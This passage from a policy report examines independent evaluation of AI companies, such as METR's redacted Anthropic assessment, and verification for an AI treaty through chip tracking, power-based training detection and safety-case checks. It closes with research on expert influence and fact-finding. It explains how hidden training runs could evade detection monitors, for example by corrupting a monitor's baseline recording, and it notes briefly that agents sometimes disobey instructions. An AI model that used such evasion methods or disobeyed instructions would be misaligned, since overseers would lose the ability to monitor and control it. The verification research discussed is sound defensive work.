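METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from it, and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

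Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would hurt Anthropic commercially and show other companies how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument, because publishing a better training method could do more harm than withholding the evidence for an estimate.

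But it leaves readers with a conclusion they mostly cannot test. They can examine METR's reasoning about benchmark scores and see how much the estimate moves under different assumptions, but they can't see most of the evidence about bottlenecks, the shortages of data, computing power or new ideas that might slow progress. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the following 12 months, but it changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more information. A different expert with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

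METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on questions that divided its own team, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. If the evidence were a simple measurement, they would only need to trust METR to copy it correctly.

One reason to take the hidden evidence more seriously is that, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The researchers therefore probably changed their minds because of what they saw, and a conclusion that surprises the people who reach it is better evidence than one that confirms their expectations. Anthropic's interests are harder to judge because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and rapid progress might attract investors but alarm regulators.

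A second evaluator could provide a better check without publishing the secrets. It would need the same data and would reach its own conclusion before reading METR's, as the four seismic data centres did in 1991 when they analysed the same signals. If the two evaluators disagreed, the public would learn how much their conclusions depended on judgment. Mowshowitz repeats another suggestion, that the US Congress subpoena the material. This would let people with the power to make rules see it, though few of them could interpret it without help.

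The newer terms for METR's embedded team should allow more disclosure, because Anthropic can now require only narrowly defined redactions and METR can publicly dispute them. The company still withholds model architecture, so a finding that depends on an unusual design could remain impossible to explain. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace and announce new safety measures within weeks. If it does, METR's report may deserve some of the credit, but Amodei had already named the acceleration as his first concern in September, nearly two months before METR published.

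### From invitation to legal duty

Every arrangement described so far depends on the consent of the company being assessed, which chooses the evaluators and agrees the scope with them. State law can remove some of that choice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks. The act does not require an outside audit, but a company that writes embedded evaluation into its framework would have to change a public document to drop the practice. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

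The California law also lets companies redact the required documents to protect trade secrets and security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed similar explanations. Keeping the full version could matter more than explaining the redactions, because an investigator with legal powers might later ask for it.

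In 2025, Illinois legislators introduced House Bill 3506, which would require large developers to hire an outside auditor at least once a year to report on whether they had followed their own safety protocols. A company could not skip the assessment in a year when it expected bad results, but it would still choose and pay the auditor, as companies do for their financial audits.

Compulsory audits can also be narrower than voluntary assessments. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its protocol may have no reason to ask whether the protocol is adequate. METR's most useful criticism of Anthropic was that a literally true statement led readers to underestimate how fast the company's research was accelerating. To catch such a problem, an auditor would need a mandate to examine the company's claims as well as its compliance, and the right to read the private version of its reports.

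## What would have to be verified in an AI treaty

The evaluators inside AI companies work for companies that invited them, but under an AI treaty, governments would have to check rivals that might be trying to deceive them. Before any diplomat has a negotiating mandate, a preparatory technical body could work out which chips count as AI chips, the smallest cluster inspectors would need to worry about, and how often each detection method fails or raises a false alarm. Governments would still have to decide how much AI development to allow, how much risk of cheating to accept, and whether to let foreign inspectors in.

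Even the basic terms are unsettled. Before American and Chinese officials met in September 2026, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that they would try to agree on questions such as "what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

Inspectors might have to check how many AI chips a country has and where they are, what a training run or deployed model on those chips is doing, and whether a developer's safety case is sound and whether the developer follows it. Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't show what they compute, nor would a complete record of a training run prove that the resulting model is safe.

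### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to keep track of chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This could start immediately if governments allowed it. Alternatively, chips could report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. The operator can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. The weak point is that anyone who extracts the secret key identifying the chip can have another device answer from where the chip is supposed to be.

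Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. A training run that needs 100,000 chips could be split among 20 clusters of 5,000 H100s, a common AI chip. Each cluster would need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. Even if splitting up the work made it 30 per cent more expensive, a government determined to cheat could still afford it. Chip factories are easier to watch because fewer than 20 are needed to make AI chips.

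Monitoring chip factories doesn't account for chips already sold. If a country with a million chips left 2 per cent off its first declaration, it would have 20,000 undeclared chips, enough for four hidden clusters. Researchers are still working out where such clusters could be hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers whether heat, sound or images would reveal a cluster on the seabed, and whether anyone could train a frontier model there.

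### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can check a data centre for banned training runs without understanding everything it does. In a method Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, the operator keeps a register of its chips' work, and inspectors re-run parts of that work on computers both sides trust. They then assess whether the unverified chip time would be enough for a banned run.

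For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can verify 95 per cent of them, 360,000 remain unverified. A banned run that needs a million chip-hours could not fit into that remainder, but it could fit into the unverified hours of three such sites, or of one site over three months. Inspectors therefore have to add up the unverified chip-hours across the whole country.

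Another approach makes banned training impractical. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's questions and answers are small. A treaty could therefore allow groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read any code.

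*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) proposes that the verifier record timestamped fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. The verifier could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. This would help expose undeclared work at a known site, but it could not reveal undeclared sites.

### Checking a safety case

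In a safety case, a developer may argue that its AI system isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it can be trusted to behave well, or that AI advisers who have earned trust consider it safe. Scher and Thiergart outline how one state could check that another's developers follow their safety cases:

1. The developer submits its case, including the model's architecture, training data, planned tests, safeguards and permitted uses. An international body approves or rejects it.
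2. Inspectors re-run parts of the training to check that the developer trained the model as it said.
3. They re-run the safety tests too, or have them run in a protected area of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. They also confirm that the developer tested the same model it deploys.
4. They check that the promised safeguards, such as software that screens the model's outputs, are working wherever the model runs. This is much easier if the model never leaves a few secure data centres.
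5. They look for frontier AI development that has no approved safety case.

Monitoring and experiments cost money, so a developer might depart from a case it wrote itself. It might also depart from a case that covers only AI research if using the model to run a drug company would be profitable.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on secure chips, but a government's engineers may be able to break into today's chips and make them report a false result. Inspectors might therefore need to read the code themselves to see what the programs do. Scher and Thiergart say that governments would probably have to grant this access if they needed to verify safety cases soon. Anthropic doesn't show its model architecture even to the evaluators it invited, but a treaty inspector could hardly check step 2 without seeing it.

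All this would show that a developer was following its safety case, but not that the case was sound. The approving body would have to judge the argument, which would be hard because the science of testing AI models is still immature. Its members would also have conflicting interests. If the body worked by consensus, a government could block a rival's best model for commercial reasons and claim that its objection was scientific.

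### Six layers of verification

The most detailed proposal is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025). It draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts, and describes six kinds of evidence, or layers, that states could combine. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips in use for several months.

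| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main costs | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which models, code and data a chip used | Some are common, but none is secure enough | Replacing insecure chips | Detailed records of the chips' work |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Needs research; strongest versions need new hardware | Taps and trusted computers for analysis | Data passing between chips |
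| Sensors such as power meters | Computing that the declared work can't explain | Needs research, but could be added to existing chips | Sensors, sealed enclosures and trusted computers | Little from power readings, more from re-running work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about | Could start soon | Protecting and rewarding staff | Whatever staff disclose |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Could start soon | Staff time, and possible abuse of lie detection | Whatever the questions touch on |
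| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | Already in use | Mistrust, and evidence that others can't check | Potentially anything |

Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, and that the layers are largely independent. If each missed half of all violations independently of the others, all six together would miss less than 2 per cent. But a government that frightens its engineers into silence defeats both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Network taps and sensors may rely on the same trusted computers, so one attack on those computers could disable both layers. If the six layers worked like two independent ones, they would miss a quarter of violations.

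The authors found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but most are still only proposals. They expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people are closer to ready, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that picks loyal staff.

### What tests have demonstrated

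In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* pointed out that researchers had not systematically tested whether software could still recognise AI training when an operator disguised it. Several papers from 2026 address this gap, mostly by measuring electricity use, which a verifier can do without trusting the chip.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two studies of software for detecting banned work on AI chips. One team distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy by measuring the current a chip drew, and another reached 98 per cent using readings from the chip itself. Both had trained their software on examples of banned work. When operators disguised such work in certain ways the software had not seen before, detection fell as low as 48 per cent in the first study and 43 per cent in the second, though the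 first team recovered most of the loss with an additional test.

Kimpson tried the opposite approach, which Scher and Thiergart had suggested. He recorded an H200 chip doing only permitted work, either answering requests or sitting idle, and had software flag anything that looked different. He then hid 188 bursts of training, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among the permitted work. The software detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

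This is a real demonstration, but it used a single chip and a small model. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a verifier monitoring 10,000 chips would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The verifier could wait for many chips to raise the alarm together, since large training runs use thousands, but an experiment on one chip can't show how often false alarms coincide. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an operator who studies it and adjusts the disguise.

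Kimpson found an easy way to defeat the monitor. The software sets its alarm threshold using a recording of about half an hour of permitted work. An operator who slipped 90 seconds of training into that recording could make the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor would still flag undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it that way would think it worked.

Meters on individual chips would also be hard to install everywhere. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies a single meter for a whole facility. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. This rhythm drifts as chips slow down or overheat, and the paper adapts a method from sonar to track it. In simulations, the method detected at least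 96 per cent of undisguised training, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time.

Drastically varying the amount of work in each cycle was the only one of eight disguises that worked well. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result, so a 100-day training run would take 193 to 367 days on the same chips. However, the power readings came from a mathematical model, and other work with a similar rhythm also triggers the alarm.

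### A joint trial without a treaty

Rival states could find out how well such methods work before they agree to any limits. The following design and its numbers are made up for illustration.

The United States and China each set up four small clusters of H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Kimpson tested the same type of chip. The clusters run only public models, so neither side exposes its own. Every day for 20 days, each host declares what its clusters will do. A referee from a third country chooses 60 of the 160 daily sessions by lot and secretly tells the hosts to hide a training run in each, using any disguise they like. The other country's scientists see the declaration and the meter readings, then judge whether the cluster did anything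 undeclared. A third team analyses the same readings separately, as the seismic data centres did in 1991.

Suppose the scientists find 57 of the 60 hidden runs and wrongly accuse the host in 2 of the 100 honest sessions. Their detection rate is 95 per cent, though with so few sessions the true rate could plausibly be from 86 to 98 per cent. The false-alarm rate is 2 per cent, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 7 per cent.

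Negotiators could use these figures to decide when alarms should lead to an inspection. If a treaty covered 100 sites, a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent a day would mean about 730 false alarms a year, more than any government would let inspectors follow up. If the treaty instead required alarms on three days in a row, and errors on different days were independent, a false alarm would occur only about once every three years. Inspectors would still have an 86 per cent chance of catching a violation in any three-day period. But a site whose normal work resembles training might trigger the alarm every day. The trial could test for this by having some clusters repeat the same honest work all week.

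Hosts should also be allowed to corrupt the initial recordings and improve their disguises during the trial, because a real cheat would do both. The two governments would have to agree in advance to publish the results, however embarrassing. Even a successful trial would not show that anyone could find an undeclared site, or that methods that work on small clusters would work on 100,000 chips.

### What companies and governments have asked for

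On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed the letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

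The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no company believes it can risk slowing down alone. A way to verify that competitors were slowing down too would remove part of that problem, so the letter is in effect a request for the kind of technical preparation described here. Companies can easily support this request because it doesn't commit them to using the verification tools.

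American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but not again until 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in May 2026, and officials met that September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and the AI talks took place alongside trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Economic officials are unlikely to measure false-alarm rates themselves, but they could ask scientists to do so.

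After the Washington summit, both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents, which was a political commitment to communicate (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). This exchange was still only a plan, but it could eventually help the two countries judge each other's safety cases.

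### The American and Chinese accounts of November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.)

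The Chinese account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. This is compatible with Bessent's version but doesn't confirm a specific promise about military decisions.

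Bessent's wording also varied. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" and then said that no "major military operation" should begin without one. The second version would leave smaller attacks to machines. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The RAND proposal would help little because it covers thousands of chips working for months, while software that recommends a target might run on very few.

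Trump also sent mixed signals about regulation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and, according to Interfax-Ukraine, would not allow it. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). These statements are consistent if he rejects rules made by international organisations but would accept a deal between the two leading powers. A technical body that reported only to Washington and Beijing might therefore have a better chance of American support than one under the United Nations.

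Chinese commentators saw a different limit on cooperation. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the economist Cui Fan says that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened limits on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. This matters for verification because counting China's chips would also show the United States how well its export controls were working.

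### Would technical study delay agreement or leak secrets?

Technical preparation can be slow. Scher and Thiergart proposed recording the signatures of permitted work in November 2024. Kimpson published his test two years later and had found no earlier study that tried it with sensors outside the chip. Governments that don't want a treaty could keep asking for more experiments, and new data could harden their positions, as happened after the nuclear tests of 1958.

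Supporters reply that nobody can design an agreement without such work. A limit on training runs does require it, because negotiators would have to know which chips to count and how many alarms to expect, but some agreements don't. The United States and China set up their incident channel without any joint experiments. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verified even if governments needed them very soon, because inspectors with enough access can often substitute for missing technology. An early treaty could start with inspectors, cameras and interviews, then replace some of them with less intrusive sensors. Technical work could go on during the negotiations, with a fixed deadline for results to make it harder to use as an excuse for waiting.

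The risk to secrets depends on what inspectors see. A trial on licensed chips with public models would expose very little that companies want to protect, but inspectors who read a developer's code could learn how to copy its best work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, concedes that verification could leak sensitive information and accepts this on the grounds that a race to superintelligence would be worse. Readers who consider a catastrophe less likely may judge this trade-off differently.

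A trial would also teach each side how to evade the other's monitoring. Governments should keep their intelligence methods out of it, since many work only while they are secret. This is less of a concern for meters and software, because a monitor that fails once the other side understands it would be a poor basis for a treaty, and it is better to discover that before signing one. The results of a single trial would not stay valid for long. Scher and Thiergart warn that much more capable AI could find ways around today's verification methods, and inspectors may be relying on hardware that takes years to replace.

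## What comparative studies and experiments show about findings and commitments

American and Chinese officials might learn from a trial of monitoring methods exactly how often inspectors would miss a violation, but the officials could still refuse to sign a treaty. Researchers can't easily tell from a single case how much a finding mattered, because they can't rerun the negotiation without it. They have tried to address this problem by comparing many cases, having volunteers play simplified negotiations for money, and giving people differently worded reports of the same events.

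### Networks of experts

The best-known comparative work began with the political scientist Peter Haas, who wanted to know how governments decide what they want when they don't understand a problem. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal International Organization, Haas (1992) argues that they often rely on "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share certain values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. A group of economists who agreed on what causes unemployment and were pressing governments to adopt the same cure would qualify, but economists in general don't, because they disagree about the cause.

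Officials facing an unfamiliar problem turn to such a network for an explanation, and the explanation affects what they think their country's interests are. Some of the experts then take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, which helps their views last. Haas expects experts to have the most influence when governments are regulating something for the first time and officials have no strong opinions about it.

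The special issue covers seven groups of experts. Five were epistemic communities, working on trade in services, nuclear arms control, whaling, the ozone layer and food aid. The other two, banking regulators and the economists who planned the Anglo-American settlement after the Second World War, only resembled them. Researchers using Haas's method assess a group's influence without giving it a score. They identify the members, for example from delegation lists, and work out their beliefs from publications, speeches and interviews. They then trace what the members did, ask which realistic alternatives their advice ruled out, and look for other explanations of what governments decided.

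The contributors concluded that experts on services, arms control, whaling and ozone had framed the issues early and helped bring about the outcomes they preferred. The post-war economists were less successful because they could agree only on matters remote from political fights. Haas also cites research on agreements to manage commodity trade, where experts came to agree that cooperation would not benefit the participants jointly, and efforts to coordinate policy collapsed. That finding may have been useful, but it would count as a failure if success were measured by the number of treaties.

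### The trouble with studying successes

Researchers like to study existing treaties because they offer an outcome to explain and plenty of documents. But if researchers choose cases because a treaty followed, they can easily give experts too much credit. Suppose experts agree about 80 of 100 hazards, governments sign treaties on 20 of the 100, and expert agreement makes no difference. Experts will still have agreed about roughly 16 of the 20 hazards with treaties. A researcher who studies only those 20 will find agreement in about 80 per cent of them and may conclude that it matters a great deal. The researcher would have to look at the 80 hazards without a treaty to find that experts agreed about the same share of those, roughly 64.

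This criticism applies to some of the work on epistemic communities. The special issue included a case in which politics limited the experts, but experts got what they wanted in four of its seven cases. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research concentrated narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. A single case can show how experts persuaded a minister, but it provides little evidence of how often experts fail.

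Haas saw part of the problem and recommended comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where it wasn't, and looking at policies before, during and after its activity. This is an improvement, but experts don't choose countries at random. They may be most active where officials already want to act, so a country with more experts and stricter rules might have adopted the same rules without the experts. Haas also acknowledged that governments often respond differently to the same scientific consensus, citing a comparison of how the United States and Britain assessed the cancer risk of two pesticides, aldrin and dieldrin.

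### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

William Clark, Ronald Mitchell, David Cash and colleagues asked why decision-makers use some scientific assessments and ignore others. Their project on global environmental assessments covered subjects including climate change, biosafety and long-lasting chemical pollutants, and compared how people in Maine and Hawaii used information about rising seas. The comparison gave the researchers more variety than a set of treaties would, because different places had received information about the same hazard.

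Researchers have explained an assessment's influence by three qualities. An assessment is relevant, or "salient", if it answers a question that decision-makers face, and credible if its evidence and reasoning are scientifically sound. It is legitimate if the people affected think its authors worked fairly and considered their interests. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), by Cash and colleagues, concluded that efforts to connect science with action are more likely to work when they improve all three qualities together. According to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later article on warning the public about eruptions, this conclusion drew on more than 30 case studies.

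Improving one quality can damage another. In a related paper, Cash, Clark and Alcock examined these trade-offs in American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasts and North Atlantic fisheries. A fisheries panel that admits representatives of the fishing fleet, for example, may ask more useful questions and seem fairer to the crews, but outside biologists may trust its estimates of the fish stock less. The same problem explains some of the dispute over letting governments approve the climate panel's summaries.

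The three qualities are hard to measure separately from the influence they are supposed to explain. Researchers usually rely on participants' accounts, and a minister who used a report has good reason to call it sound and fair afterwards. Influence is also hard to measure because, as *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy*, an article about trial policies, explains, so many things affect a decision that it is hard to show what the evidence contributed. The article therefore studies whether decision-makers' views had changed, which is easier to measure but can't show that a government acted differently.

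Other researchers later statistically compared cases from around the world in which decision-makers had received similar information about what ecosystems provide to people. They found that legitimacy was more often associated with impact than credibility or relevance was. This somewhat supports giving many countries seats on a panel, as the UN did with its AI panel. But the sample included only cases in which people had applied the information to decisions, so it can't show why others ignored similar information.

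### A game about a danger point

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used laboratory games to test whether people are better at preventing a shared disaster when they know exactly how much they have to do.

In these threshold games, each player receives some money and can spend part of it on a common effort. Unless the group's total reaches a threshold, everyone suffers a large loss, including those who contributed. Players may propose a target for the group and pledge a contribution, but pledges are not binding. Players keep whatever money they have left at the end, so their choices have real costs.

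A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how the incentives work. Ten players can each buy up to 20 chips at €1 a chip. Suppose first that there is no threshold, and every chip bought reduces each player's eventual loss by 20 cents. A chip then saves the group €2 but saves its buyer only 20 cents, so the buyer is 80 cents worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does best by buying no chips even though everyone would be better off if everyone bought them. A promise to buy chips doesn't help, because each player still gains by breaking it.

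Now suppose that each player will lose €20 unless the group buys at least 100 chips. The players agree to buy ten each. A player who secretly buys nine saves €1 but brings the total down to 99 and loses €20, so nobody has a reason to cheat. It is also stable for everyone to buy nothing, because one person can't reach 100 alone and would waste money trying. The players therefore have a coordination problem, in which they need to settle on a fair division and be confident that the others will stick to it, but nobody has to be forced. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe."

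If the players don't know the threshold, the dilemma comes back. If the threshold is equally likely to be any whole number from 51 to 150, each chip in that range raises the chance of avoiding the loss by one percentage point. That is worth 20 cents to the buyer (one per cent of €20), the same as a chip was worth when there was no threshold. The ten players would still be better off if they each bought 15 chips, which would cost each of them €15 and certainly save €20, but any one of them would do better by letting the others pay.

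| What the players know | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Best choice for a selfish player |
|---|---|---|
| No threshold; each chip cuts everyone's loss by 20 cents | €0.20 | Buy nothing |
| Threshold 100, loss €20 | €20 for the hundredth chip | Buy ten if the others will |
| Threshold 100, loss between €15 and €25 | €20 on average for the hundredth chip | Buy ten if the others will |
| Threshold between 51 and 150, loss €20 | €0.20 | Buy nothing |
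| Threshold between 96 and 105, loss €20 | €2 for each chip in that range | Buy a share if the others will |

Knowing the size of the loss is therefore not enough. In the fourth row, the players know they stand to lose exactly €20, but no single chip is likely to make the difference. In the third row, they don't know how large the loss would be, but this doesn't matter because even the smallest possible loss exceeds the €10 that each has to pay.

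The games confirmed this. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, even when they were unsure about the size of the loss. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could lie anywhere within a wide range.

### How much certainty is enough

Real experts can rarely name an exact danger point, so it matters whether a good estimate is enough. In the simplified game, a chip is worth buying if the loss divided by the number of possible thresholds is more than the chip's price. With a loss of €20 and a price of €1, that means fewer than 20 possible thresholds. If research cuts the number from 100 to 50, a chip's value rises from 20 cents to 40, and selfish players still buy nothing. If it cuts the number from 25 to 15, the value rises from 80 cents to €1.33, and an agreement can hold.

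Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived a threshold of uncertainty below which groups should succeed and above which they should fail. Their laboratory results strongly supported this prediction, and behaviour changed sharply near the threshold. An expert panel could therefore reduce uncertainty for years without making an agreement any easier, and then make a large difference with one more modest reduction.

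Later experiments found the same difficulty in games where players could communicate and in games where they started with unequal sums. Players did especially badly when they didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better when some members signalled early that they would contribute and were willing to share the burden fairly. Players also cooperated more with an uncertain threshold than with none, so warning people about a danger point seems to help somewhat even if nobody can locate it.

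When players knew the threshold, their proposals, pledges and payments were all close together. When they didn't, they pledged less than they had proposed for the group and then paid less than they had pledged. Governments did something similar in the 1992 climate convention, when they accepted the goal of preventing dangerous climate change without promising any cuts.

### What students can show about governments

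The volunteers in such games are usually students with a few euros at stake. A government has to satisfy companies, voters and often a legislature, and the people who pay for a treaty may not be the ones it protects. Countries also differ far more than players do. If two countries disagreed about who should buy most of the chips, they could fail even if they knew the threshold exactly.

However, governments can change the rules, unlike players in the standard game. The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made free-riding expensive, and its members agreed to cut CFCs without knowing of a sharp danger point. In the simplified game, a fine of €1.01 for every missing chip, one cent more than the chip's price, would solve the dilemma at any level of uncertainty, provided someone could count the chips and collect the money.

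The experiments are therefore better evidence that uncertainty about a threshold hinders cooperation than that governments would cooperate if the uncertainty disappeared. It hindered participants even though they had an easier task than diplomats and no lobby groups to satisfy. It probably hinders cooperation on AI as well. The UN's panel can report that agents sometimes disobey instructions, but nobody can say how capable an agent would have to be before people lost control of it, or whether such a point exists. Each government can then tell itself that one more training run is unlikely to pass that point.

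The games also make things easier because the experimenter announces the facts, whereas a real fact-finding body has to persuade its readers. Players may be told that the threshold is uncertain, but they have no reason to suspect that a rival invented it.

### Belief in reports about war

The legal scholar Shiri Krebs has tested whether people believe fact-finding reports that accuse their own side. She opens one paper with the American air attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, which killed 42 people. The American military, NATO, the UN mission in Afghanistan and Doctors Without Borders all investigated, but their reports disagreed even about how long the attack lasted. The UN mission found that it lasted about an hour and might be a war crime, while the American military found that it lasted 30 minutes and was not a war crime.

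Krebs wondered whether legal language was part of the problem. In survey experiments, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a text, then compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference in belief between large groups probably comes from the wording rather than from differences between the readers.

*The Legalization of Truth in International Fact-Finding* (Krebs, 2016) describes two experiments on representative samples of Americans, 1,000 in 2013 and 2,000 in 2014. Reports were less persuasive when they gave a yes-or-no legal verdict or used charged terms such as "war crimes". The verdict mattered more than whether people liked the institution that issued it. Moral arguments also seemed better than legal ones at persuading Americans that offenders on their own side should face consequences. *The Efficacy of International Law and Its Fact-Finding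 Institutions* (Krebs, 2015), which apparently draws on the same experiments, reports that the findings of war-crimes investigations divided Americans along party and ideological lines.

*Law Wars* (Krebs 2020) describes a January 2017 experiment with a representative sample of about 2,000 Jewish Israelis. The words "war crimes" made participants significantly less willing to believe information about Palestinian casualties. The label did not increase their empathy for the victims, and it was more likely to produce anger and resentment than guilt or shame. Beliefs also varied with participants' religiosity and politics, and with the body that had issued the report they read.

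The experiment gives stronger evidence about the label than about national loyalty, because Krebs could randomly assign who read the words "war crimes" but not who was Israeli or religious. Religious readers may differ from secular ones in many other ways that affect whether they believe a report. In *Designing international fact-finding* (2018), Krebs uses social psychology to explain the role of loyalty. She argues that the adversarial, either-or categories of law cause a society accused of wrongdoing to reject the facts along with the accusation.

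Readers may also have a more rational reason for doubt. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that some alleged deaths happened. She believes a fair investigator would report them 90 per cent of the time if they had happened and 10 per cent of the time if they hadn't, while a hostile investigator would report them either way. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the investigator is hostile, the report raises her belief in the deaths to about 77 per cent. If the words "war crimes" make her think there is a 60 per cent chance of hostility, her belief rises only to 60 per cent. In this invented example, the reader loses confidence in the facts without getting angry, because she takes the accusation as a sign of bias. An investigator known to be fair would then lose less credibility by using the label.

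Krebs recommends wartime investigations that don't assign blame. This supports the UN's early practice of reporting chemical weapons use without naming the culprit. But her experiments tested only the public of the accused country. In other countries, a clear legal finding may help a government persuade its voters to accept sanctions. One compromise would be to publish the facts first and have different authors publish the legal judgment later.

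An investigating body can't assume that the injured side will welcome it. Chapman and Chaudoin's *Public Reactions to International Legal Institutions* (2017) argues that people's support for the International Criminal Court depends on how close they are to what it is investigating, and that both perpetrators and victims can be hesitant about its involvement. The paper uses a survey experiment in Kyrgyzstan, which had recently experienced serious violence.

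Diplomats and intelligence analysts may still disagree about a report, even though they know more than the citizens in these surveys and can question its authors. *Towards a Model of (Insider) Witness Assessments in International Crime Cases* gave 160 practitioners accounts of a witness and asked how they would assess the evidence. They sometimes interpreted the same detail in opposite ways, and their opinion of the witness affected their opinion of the testimony. Professionals can therefore disagree about a report even if none of them is loyal to either side.

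### Does uncertainty help or hurt?

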